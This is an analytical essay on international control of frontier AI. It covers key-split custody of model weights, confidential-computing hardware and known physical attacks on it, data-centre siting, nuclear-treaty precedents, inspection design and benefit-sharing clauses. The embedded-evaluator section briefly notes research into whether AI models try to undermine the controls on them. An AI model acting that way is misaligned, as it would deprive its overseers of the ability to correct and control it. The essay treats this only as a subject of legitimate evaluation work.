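In practice, the states would encrypt the weights and split only the key, and the encrypted file could be stored almost anywhere. Each state's part is as long as the secret being split, so splitting the weights of a trillion-parameter model would give every state about a terabyte to guard, compared with 32 bytes for a typical key.

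Forethought doesn't specify how many of the nine founders' parts should be needed to rebuild the key. If five were enough, the US could rebuild it with its four Five Eyes partners, without the four founders from the chip supply chain. Requiring six would prevent this. The other eight founders could still recover the model if the US left, and the key could still be rebuilt if any three parts were lost.

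### The weights have to be readable somewhere

Existing methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model, so some machine has to rebuild the key and decrypt the weights before the model can run. Whoever controls that machine could keep a copy of the decrypted weights, and would then never need the other states' parts of the key again. Holding part of a key therefore gives a state less control than having to sign each training request, because a state can refuse to sign the next one.

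Shared custody has to begin before training does, because training produces the weights in readable form. If an American company trains a model in Texas, then encrypts the weights and splits the key among nine governments, the eight foreign governments have to trust that nobody in Texas kept a readable copy.

*Confidential computing* is the main defence available today. It keeps data encrypted while a machine works on it, so the machine's operator can't read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 chips. The hardware encrypts the links between the chips and produces a signed record of the software loaded at startup, which others can check remotely. States could check this record and release their parts of the key only to a machine running an approved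 program that answers questions but never exports the weights.

The protections slow servers modestly. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, found that well-configured servers lost about 1–3% of their speed when running models and 10–13% when training them. The training figure comes from a single server, and a frontier run links thousands, so the slowdown there could be greater. They also assumed that the protections work and measured only the slowdown.

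That security is doubtful when the attacker is the host government. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that a device placed between a processor and its memory could reveal some of the encrypted data. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the affected processors, including the Xeon 6 family used in Asad and Grunseid's server. Intel considers physical attacks of this type outside the scope of its product's protection. That may be reasonable for a bank renting servers from a cloud company, but a host government can take a server to a laboratory and work on it for months. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trend has been towards very low overhead, even when this reduces resistance to physical attack.

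Researchers also disagree about whether the AI chip's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 lacks this protection and reported that the next generation, Blackwell, would add it. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights on Blackwell chips as encrypted in memory. But *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the weights are unencrypted in memory on both generations, protected only by rules about which programs may read them. States should have their own engineers settle this before relying on either account.

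Ansari argues that the realistic standard for AI hardware is that tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections, because no device can be completely tamper-proof. This standard works for limits on training, since other states have time to respond to a broken seal, but it works much less well for protecting weights. Aarne and Petrie warn that extracting a powerful model may require compromising only one device, and by the time an inspector finds the broken seal, the copy is already elsewhere.

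### What a host state can seize

A government can send soldiers into any data centre on its territory. What it gains depends on what the data centre was doing.

| Use of the site | What the host gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Storing weights | An encrypted file | Enough key parts to read it |
| Running a model | Chips with the weights loaded | A way past the chips' defences |
| Training a model | Chips, code, data and an unfinished model | Time and electricity to finish the run |

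Stored weights are the easiest to protect. The host can delete its file, but the others can keep spare copies.

A site that runs models is harder to protect. A cap on outgoing traffic would slow down an online thief, since copying a terabyte at 100 kilobytes a second takes almost four months, but it would not stop the host government from removing the servers. The states could also divide the running model, with the first half of its layers in the US and the second half in Europe. Data would then have to cross the Atlantic and back for each word, or piece of a word, before the model could start on the next. At 0.07 seconds per round trip, each conversation could produce about 14 words or pieces a second, which is slow but usable. Neither host would have the whole model, though one with half the layers could probably train replacements for the rest at much less than the original cost.

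Model weights are hardest to divide among states during training. Runs spread over several sites usually give each site a complete copy of the model and a different share of the data, so if a run were split between Texas and the Netherlands, the whole model could be stolen from either site. Dividing the model's layers between the sites would avoid this, but it would send much more data across the ocean and slow the run.

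### Where to put the data centres

A single shared site is the cheapest to guard and the fastest for training, but it gives its host control of all the weights and computing hardware. Putting the site in a small neutral country would keep a leading state from controlling it in ordinary times. However, few such countries could power the largest training runs, and none could defend the site against the US or China.

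If the project's data centres are spread among several states, a state that seizes those on its territory leaves the others with theirs. Forethought proposes splitting compute evenly between the US and the other eight founders. If the eight shared their half equally, each would have about 6% of the total, and the US would have eight times as much as any of them. They would match the US only if they kept working together after the project broke up. If the project had 100 units of compute and American companies had another 50 in ordinary data centres, the US could seize its half of the project and add the companies' compute, giving it 100 units to the others' 50. Much of the world's AI compute is already American, so a balance would require building a lot more in other countries.

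Placing sites in excluded states would protect those states best against a cut-off, because they could keep running models locally if they lost access to data centres abroad. Leading states would reasonably object that the weights are easier to steal there, since every additional site needs guards and trustworthy staff. A sensible compromise would be a few regional sites, owned by the international institution and large enough to run models for their region but far too small to train a new one. The leading states could still withhold newer models and spare parts, so the protection would weaken over a few years.

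### The plan to spread nuclear plants

American officials worked through the same siting problem in 1946, when only the US had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on international control. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led its technical advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

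The advisers didn't think inspectors could police national nuclear industries. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would carry out every "intrinsically dangerous" activity: mining uranium, producing plutonium and enriched uranium, and researching explosives. States and companies would keep the safer work, such as medical research and some power reactors, under licence. This division would make cheating easier to detect. An inspector at a national uranium mine has to find out where the ore is going, but if only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation.

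The Authority's plants would each be on some country's territory, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that the Authority couldn't defend them against that country's army. International guards would provide little more than token protection. The main protection would be a "strategic balance", written into the charter, under which other nations had similar plants within their own borders. A country that seized the plants on its territory would alarm the others and gain no immediate advantage, because it would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war. Keeping stockpiles small and making the plants hard to convert would lengthen the delay.

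This check didn't depend on a vote or on anyone's willingness to punish, but it was weak during the transition. In 1946 all the large plants were American, and the advisers reassured their government that the plants would stay in the US throughout, leaving it "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. Other countries would have had to trust the US until the balance existed.

### Baruch's changes and the veto

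President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. His speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and the distribution of plants but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences that included seizing a plant. No permanent member of the Security Council would have been able to use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch thought a country might make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that this left no time for long debates.

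*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties, apparently because they thought them unworkable. The US had itself insisted on the veto when the UN was founded because it didn't want other countries to order American forces into action.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe two further changes. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. The survey would have revealed Soviet secrets early while the US gave up little, so the US could have abandoned the process halfway through and lost almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

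The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The US would have had to disarm before anyone could verify that others weren't building bombs.

The veto became the most visible point of dispute, though it probably mattered less than either side claimed. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. A Security Council vote wouldn't have made that war easier to win, and a Soviet veto couldn't have stopped the US from fighting it. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control body take some decisions by majority. Wu suggests the US may have missed a chance to bargain by refusing to explore the offer.

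### Why the plan failed

In December 1946 the American plan received ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The talks continued without progress until November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, three years after the talks began. American estimates of how long the Soviets would need had ranged from 5 to 25 years, and Wu thinks these estimates encouraged the US to believe that it could get control on its own terms.

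Better drafting probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find many causes for its failure, several of which might have been enough on their own. The US had sent most of its army home and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. It never specified the conditions for giving up its bombs, and it tested two more within weeks of Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union didn't want foreign inspectors on its territory or an agreement that froze it in second place. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

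Delay also made the plan harder to carry out. A 1950 American paper, published by the U.S. State Department, listed the Soviet bomb and the large accumulated stocks of uranium and plutonium as serious new problems. Anyone with a hidden stockpile could have made bombs without a plant.

### What changes when the asset can be copied

Model weights resemble that hidden stockpile more than they resemble a plant. Seizing a data centre raises the same alarm as seizing a reactor, but copying a weights file raises none and leaves the original in place. The year of warning also disappears, because a host with readable weights and working chips could use the model the same day.

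Copying also makes one part of the balance much easier to achieve. In 1946, giving another country an equivalent plant would have taken years. An AI project could give every founder an encrypted copy of the weights in an afternoon. A host that broke away would then have nothing the others lacked, as long as they could rebuild the key without that host and had enough chips to run the model. Copying the weights does not shorten the time it takes to install those chips.

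Even an equal division might not last. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. A country with twice as many plutonium plants as its rival might gain almost nothing from the difference, but one that kept twice as much compute after a seizure could train the next model sooner and use it to extend its lead. The balance therefore has to include the capacity to train new models.

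The order of the steps matters as much as it did in the Baruch Plan. If a leading state promises to divide its weights and chips once the foreign sites are ready, it can withdraw just before the division and keep them all. A treaty could instead allow each larger training run only after a matching share of compute was operating abroad, so that the leading state would have to give something up each time it wanted to advance.

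### When divided custody would bind

Divided custody can stop a leading state from using a model alone only if all of the following conditions hold. Other states could watch or carry out a test for each condition.

| Condition | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|
| No readable copy has left shared custody since training began | A continuous record of every machine and drive, kept by staff from several states |
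| The host and its closest allies hold too few key parts, and the others hold enough without them | A yearly drill in which the others rebuild a test key without the host |
| The others have enough compute outside the host's territory | A week in which they run the model and part of a training job with the host disconnected |
| The host can't extract weights from a machine in its possession | Rival states' laboratories attack randomly chosen machines for months and fail |

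No record can prove that a copy doesn't exist, so at best it is very likely that the first condition is met. It can't be met for models that companies have already trained alone. An arrangement should assume that the state where those models were trained will always have them, and apply divided custody only to models that are clearly better than those.

Judging by the attack that Intel describes, today's hardware doesn't meet the last condition. Until it does, the other states should assume that a leading state hosting a model can copy it, and they should insist on having a working copy and enough chips of their own. That wouldn't stop the leading state from using the model, but the state would gain less by breaking away.

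The drills could start much sooner, with an older model and a small cluster of chips. If the other founders can't run even that model for a week without American staff, software updates or cloud accounts, their key parts give them no real independence from the US.

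## Inspecting the leading states

Drills and sealed machines reassure other states only if someone they trust can go into the data centre and look. Chips that report reliably on their own use are years away, so for now that means sending people. A treaty that opens the leading states to inspectors has to settle six questions:

1. Who inspects? The other leading state has the skill and usually a strong motive to find a breach, but it may stay quiet if it is cheating too. A permanent secretariat is less partial, though the leading states may pay for it and choose its head. Excluded states could take turns, and they have the most to lose if the leading states cover for each other.
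2. What may the inspectors see? They could do anything from counting chips to reading training code and interviewing staff.
3. Who picks the site? A host that picks will pick a clean one.
4. How much notice does the host get? The right amount depends on how quickly it could hide a breach.
5. May the host refuse an inspector? Some right of refusal is normal, because any state might send a spy, but an unlimited right lets the host turn away everyone competent.
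6. Who receives the report? If it goes only to the leading states, the others depend on one of them to pass on bad news.

### What powerful states have accepted

Four existing or recent arrangements let inspectors into powerful states.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who picks the site | Notice | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers' voluntary offers | IAEA staff | The IAEA, from the host's list | In advance, with inspectors' names | The IAEA's board gets general conclusions |
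| Antarctic Treaty | Any of 29 states | The inspecting state | None required | All members, then the public |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (challenge inspection) | International staff | The accusing state | At least 12 hours before arrival | All members |
| New START | The US and Russia | The inspecting state, from declared sites | 32 hours before arrival | The US and Russia |

The nuclear case is the closest to a closed AI arrangement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the US, Russia, China, France and the UK as nuclear powers. All other members must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, which are checks that none of it is being diverted to weapons. The five nuclear powers accept safeguards only voluntarily. Germany, Japan and others had worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not those of the nuclear powers. According to the US Nuclear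 Regulatory Commission's page *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the US offered to accept safeguards in order to reassure such countries.

In late 2020 the US list of facilities open to IAEA inspection had close to 300 entries, according to NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*. But the IAEA had selected only about 20 of them since 1980 and was then inspecting just one, a storage vault in South Carolina. The US can take a facility off the list whenever it likes. An NRC employee accompanies the inspectors at sites the NRC licenses, and the government can shield anything it considers sensitive. NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* adds that the IAEA typically picks sites that trade internationally, that help it inspect other countries better, or that the US has asked it to choose.

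The other nuclear powers aren't much more open. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, lists 11 facilities under safeguards in 2019: three each in China, France and the UK, and one each in Russia and the US. In 2024 the IAEA worked at more than 1,300 facilities worldwide, so the five states with the largest nuclear programmes probably account for about 1% of the total. Its annual conclusion about them therefore covers only material in "selected facilities".

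The agency has good reason to spend its money elsewhere, since checking whether a country with thousands of warheads is secretly diverting material to make another would achieve little. But if an AI treaty copied this model, excluded states would have to open every large data centre to inspectors, while the leading states, whose behaviour matters most, could choose which of theirs to open.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is far more open. Any consultative party, meaning a member with a vote, can send observers to any station at any time, and the host can't reject them. Small states can share the cost, as the Czech Republic did when it inspected stations jointly with Britain in 2014–15. But only the 29 consultative parties can inspect, and a state qualifies as one by doing substantial research in Antarctica. About as many other members have no right to inspect. An AI treaty with a similar condition,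 such as running a large data centre, would prevent most states outside the leading group from inspecting. The US and the Soviet Union also had few secrets in Antarctica, so they gave up little by agreeing to inspections.

Russia and the US accepted more intrusive inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. International inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, finishing in 2017, and the US almost 28,000 tonnes, finishing in 2023. This is the best evidence that great powers will let outsiders watch sensitive work around the clock. But both governments had already decided to give up these weapons, and a leading state will want to keep its best AI models.

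The convention also lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The 41-member executive council can stop an abusive request within 12 hours, but only with 31 votes, so a deadlocked council can't protect the host. Nobody has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. In 2018 Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, less than six months after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, but it didn't demand an inspection. An inspection that finds nothing helps the accused state. The host can also keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, which is long enough to move a small laboratory. The US has weakened the rule for itself with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national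 security, although the convention contains no such exception.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was an arrangement between equals. Each side could make 18 visits a year and named the base only after its team had arrived in the country. The host stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects under a cover that hid the warheads' design. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, so inspections took place in only nine of its 15 years. Each side could punish the other by closing its own bases, but this worked only while both wanted the visits. Other states received no inspection reports and could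 not restart the visits.

### What random visits can find

Suppose a leading state declares 50 data centres and breaks the rules at two of them. If inspectors visit *n* different sites, chosen at random, the chance that they reach at least one of the two is

1 − (50 − *n*)(49 − *n*) ÷ (50 × 49).

With 10 visits among the 50 sites, inspectors miss the first of the two sites with a probability of 40/50 and, if they do, miss the second with a probability of 39/49. They miss both 64% of the time, so they reach at least one 36% of the time. With 18 visits, the number allowed under New START, the chance of reaching at least one is 59.5%. It would take 34 visits to raise it above 90%.

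This assumes that inspectors always recognise a breach when they visit, that both sites are on the list and that the host has no say in the choice. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| Situation | 10 visits | 18 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, and inspectors always recognise a breach | 36% | 59.5% |
| Inspectors recognise only half of the breaches they visit | 19% | 33% |
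| One of the two sites is undeclared | 20% | 36% |
| Both sites are undeclared | 0% | 0% |
| The host picks the sites | 0% | 0% |
| Other evidence narrows the search to 20 sites, including both | 76% | 99% |

A host state can defeat inspections without choosing every site the inspectors visit. If it can exclude two of 50 sites on national security grounds, it will exclude the two that matter, and inspectors can visit the other 48 every week without finding anything. A treaty can protect real military secrets by limiting what inspectors see inside a building, but it shouldn't let the host put whole buildings off limits.

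Good information about where to look helps more than extra visits. Ten visits to a shortlist of 20 find a breach more often than 18 visits spread over all 50. This is a reason to give inspectors electricity data, satellite images and a safe way for employees to contact them. Inspectors should also keep some visits random, because a host that learned how they drew up the shortlist could otherwise stay off it.

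If the host can adapt, it is better to draw the sites at random each year, so that inspectors may return to one they have already visited. Inspectors who made 10 visits a year and never repeated a site would cover 30 sites in three years and have an 84% chance of reaching a permanent breach. A fresh random draw each year lowers that chance to 74%. But if inspectors never repeat a site, the host knows that any site they have left will not be inspected again for years, and it can move the forbidden work there.

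These chances also determine how large a penalty must be to deter a breach. If a leading state fears only discovery, the penalty must be at least 2.8 times the gain from the breach when the chance of discovery is 36%, and more than five times the gain when it is 19%.

### Counting chips and watching what they do

Ansari rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now and cites research that found no technological hurdles to periodic visits. The main limits are that inspections take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. More ambitious audits, which would combine short-notice visits with destructive hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, aren't feasible yet.

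The lack of continuous monitoring matters more for AI than for missiles, because a training run ends. Suppose the two sites break the rules for only three months of the year and leave no trace afterwards. Of 18 visits spread evenly over the year, four or five would fall in those months, and the chance of catching either site would drop from 59.5% to between 16% and 19%.

How much notice is acceptable depends on what the inspectors are checking. A host can't remove 100,000 chips from a building in a day, so inspectors can still count chips fairly reliably after giving 24 hours' notice. But a host can stop a forbidden run and load a permitted one within minutes, before inspectors get from the gate to the machines. To check what the chips have been doing, inspectors must either live at the site or have records the host can't alter, such as those from sealed electricity meters and network monitors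 that they installed themselves.

Having inspectors live at the sites would be affordable, though finding enough people with the right skills would be harder than paying them. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes about five people, so keeping two on duty at each of 50 sites would take 500. At $250,000 each, the cost used earlier for directors' staff, they would cost $125 million a year, or about 2% of the projected price of one leading training run in 2028.

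Resident inspectors don't help find undeclared sites. Ansari describes searching for these by their electricity use, which reveals large clusters, and with infrared images, which can show their heat. Neither method distinguishes AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published how often such methods raise false alarms. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but its accuracy is unknown when the operator disguises the work.

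Sales records could help more. If chipmakers had delivered five million advanced chips to a country and inspectors could find only 4.6 million, the government would have to explain the other 400,000. Scher and colleagues would make this easier by banning any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Any larger cluster that inspectors found in an undeclared building would then be a breach, whatever it was running. But their plan relies on intelligence agencies and police to locate most of the chips, and it gives special weight to independent checks by the US and China. Each has good reason to look for the other's hidden data centres but little reason to tell Kenya what it finds, particularly if it could trade its silence for a favour.

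Excluded states should therefore have their own right to demand a visit to an undeclared site. Britain's restraint after Salisbury suggests that states may never use such a right if it requires an open accusation. A better rule would give each constituency one routine visit a year without having to accuse anyone or give a reason, so a visit that found nothing would embarrass nobody. With 16 constituencies, the leading states would have to expect 16 surprise visits a year.

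The treaty also has to specify what happens when a host state refuses an inspection. If the host couldn't train at a site without approval, and that approval lapsed automatically after a refused visit, it would immediately lose the ability to train there. Without such a rule, the other states would first have to agree on how to respond, and Russia's refusal in 2022 shows how long a powerful state can stall.

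### Outsiders inside the AI companies

AI companies recently began letting outsiders work in their offices, which gives some idea of what an inspector could learn there. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

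An excluded state would want to know exactly this about a leading state, and finding it out took about half a year of one person's work. Doing the same at five companies every quarter would take 11 full-time people. The estimate is rough, but nobody outside could have produced it with the same evidence.

Most of this evidence is still secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence it had to leave out.

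Anthropic's terms allow this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and that Anthropic itself decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators with deep access can share reasoned conclusions instead.

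OpenAI's arrangement, from November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo is in the company for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

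OpenAI's chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the company fell far short. None of the assessors can read its internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

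Under a condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI kept the right to request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Inspectors of states should have at least this right to disclose refusals, since other governments could use a list of them to decide where to look next.

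*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to those they evaluate, and Anthropic can revoke its access at will. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but examiners have legal authority that METR lacks. Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but its presence gave the public information they wouldn't otherwise have had. METR published a finding that alarmed many people, and it also disclosed how much the company had held back.

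A treaty could keep what works and change who decides on redactions. The host could propose them, and a panel with one member from the host, one from the excluded states and one whom both accept would rule within ten days. Redactions would apply only to the published report, and vetted experts for the constituencies would read the full one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders also need to see the evidence behind a verdict, because the science of measuring whether humans could lose control of AI is so young that inspectors have no settled standards to apply. A report that a model is safe depends heavily on judgment, whereas a report that a site has 80,000 chips leaves little room for argument.

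### Whether inspectors spread secrets

The main objection to inspections is that inspectors take secrets back to their own countries. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole its key to public AI models in March and, in May, tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

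An evaluator like METR probably adds little security risk, because a frontier company already trusts thousands of employees with parts of its secrets, and the evaluator adds only six people with the same equipment and rules. A Chinese inspector in Texas would pose a greater risk, because the Chinese government has a strong interest in obtaining those secrets.

Hosts usually protect their secrets during inspections through *managed access*. The host lets inspectors in but limits what they can see, and it has to help them settle their question in some other way. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. A host with many sensitive rooms can ask inspectors to choose a few at random. New START applied the same principle by letting hosts cover their warheads. In a data centre, inspectors could count chips, check seals and read electricity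 meters without using the computers. None of this reveals the model weights or how the company trains its models, so even a rival's inspectors could do it.

Some questions need more access than that. Inspectors may be able to tell from the pattern of network traffic whether a run is training a new model or serving an old one, but not whether a model passed its safety tests. For questions like the latter, the treaty could give access only to vetted secretariat staff, under the same rules as the experts who read withheld evidence for the board. Even they could leak what they remember, so it makes sense to have many inspectors count chips and only a few read code.

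Managed access also gives a leading state many ways to obstruct inspectors. A host that is allowed to cover equipment can use this to hide evidence of a breach, and when it refuses access on grounds of secrecy, inspectors can't tell whether it is protecting a trade secret or concealing a breach. The convention requires the host to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is harmless. An AI treaty should add a deadline of, say, five days. If the host hasn't settled the question by then, the report would record the site as unverified, which would affect its approval in the same way as a refused visit.

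### Rotating the inspectors

Inspectors who stay at the same company for years make friends there, and some will hope for a job. Gyges notes that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from the labs. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if it had to be as independent as a financial auditor. These ties don't show that METR softened its findings, but a treaty can't rely on every inspector to stay impartial.

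Rotating inspectors limits how long they can build ties with the host state. It also makes bribery harder, because the host has to bribe each new inspector. And more of the excluded states will have people who have seen the inside of a frontier data centre and could later help their governments judge a report or negotiate over access.

It costs skill, though. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, whom EconoTimes quotes, stresses that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, which probably helped it to get so much done in eleven weeks. If a new inspector takes six months to become useful, the length of the term matters a lot:

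| Length of term | Share of time spent learning | Inspectors in training, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 50% | 250 |
| Three years | 17% | 83 |
| Five years | 10% | 50 |

One-year terms would help the host state, because inspectors would have little time to learn the site. Terms of three to five years seem reasonable, with a change of site halfway through. American law similarly requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, but lets the firm stay and keep its knowledge of the client.

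Each inspection team should mix inspectors from several states, rather than whole states taking turns. If Chile's inspectors covered all the sites this year and a close American ally's covered them next year, the US could put off anything it wanted to hide until next year. A team of six could have two permanent specialists from the secretariat, who would supply the experience, and one inspector from the other leading state, who would be the most motivated to find a breach. The other three would come from excluded states, in case the rival preferred to ignore a breach. They would be drawn by lot shortly before the visit, from constituencies with different patrons.

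The host could object to a few names when the secretariat first circulates the list, but not after the draw. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly gives states 30 days to object and allows no objections once the host has been notified of a visit. The institution would also need to ban inspectors from working for any company they had inspected, perhaps for two years, and pay part of their salary during the ban. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods. Inspectors from poor countries would need that pay most, because an AI company could offer them many times what their own governments do.

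## Obliging the leading states to share benefits

Most plans for a closed group include a *benefit charter*, a written duty of the leading states to share profits, access or technology with the others. They include it because inspections can show whether the leading states are keeping to the limits on their AI, but can't give other states cheaper medicine or a share of the profits. This duty is a large part of what excluded states get for giving up frontier AI, so they need to know whether they could make the leading states fulfil it.

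### How to read a benefit clause

Suppose a treaty provides that "the leading states shall endeavour to share the benefits of frontier AI with other members on fair terms." It sounds generous, but a government that tried to claim something under it would run into trouble at every step:

- Who owes the benefit? The leading states owe it together, so each can say that it's the other's turn.
- To whom? No single member has a claim of its own.
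- What, and how much? "Benefits" could mean cash, model access or a training course for officials.
- By when? There is no date, so nobody is ever late.
- Who decides a dispute? In practice, the leading states do.
- What happens on default? Nothing, and "endeavour" means that even a complete failure may not count as one.

An enforceable version would be longer and duller:

1. Companies in each leading state pay a benefit fund 3% of their worldwide revenue from frontier AI. If a company doesn't pay, its government owes the money.
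2. Payment is due 30 days after the end of each quarter. If a company doesn't supply audited accounts, the fund's auditors estimate its revenue, and their estimate stands until the company disproves it.
3. The fund passes the money on within 30 days without a vote, half in equal parts per member state and half by population.
4. Any member can take a dispute to three arbitrators, none of them from a leading state, who rule within 90 days. The leading states accept this by signing and can't withdraw their consent for claims that arose while they were members.
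5. Each leading state keeps a year's payments on deposit abroad. If a payment is 30 days late, the fund takes it from the deposit. If the state doesn't refill the deposit within another 90 days, its approvals for large training runs lapse.

If a leading state's companies earned $300 billion a year, they would owe $9 billion. A government that stopped the payments would save nothing in the first year, because the fund would take the same amount from the deposit. From the second year on, it would save $9 billion a year, so the deposit alone deters only a temporary default. To deter a permanent default, the treaty relies on the state's approvals lapsing, which works only if the state can't train without them.

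### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar bargain. Most members gave up nuclear weapons in return for two promises. Members would facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV), and they would "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament (Article VI).

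Neither article sets an amount or a firm date, and the treaty has no tribunal. A country that couldn't buy a reactor would struggle to show that anyone owed it one. It could complain at the review conference, held every five years, but the conference usually works by consensus, so the accused state can block criticism of itself. Many countries did get reactors and training, mostly because suppliers wanted to make sales or win allies. The IAEA's technical help still relies mainly on voluntary contributions.

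The Marshall Islands, where the US exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, tested Article VI in court. In April 2014 it brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for failing to negotiate. Inside Story explains that only three cases went ahead, because only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The US, Russia and China could decline to take part.

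The court never ruled on whether Britain had broken its promise. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote ended the case on the ground that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed it. A dispute existed only if Britain knew, or must have known, that the Marshall Islands was accusing it of a breach. The Marshall Islands had said at a conference in Mexico in February 2014 that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations, but Britain hadn't attended, and the statement didn't specify what Britain had done wrong. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* reports that the cases against India and Pakistan failed by nine votes to seven.

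Inside Story points out that six of the eight judges who found no dispute with Britain came from nuclear-armed states, and that none of the other eight did. If nationality had made no difference, the chance of all six being on that side would have been about 1 in 180, excluding the judge the Marshall Islands had appointed. That doesn't prove bias. The president, who is French, explained that he was following recent precedents he had once had reservations about. Still, the voting pattern is a good reason to keep nationals of the leading states off an AI tribunal.

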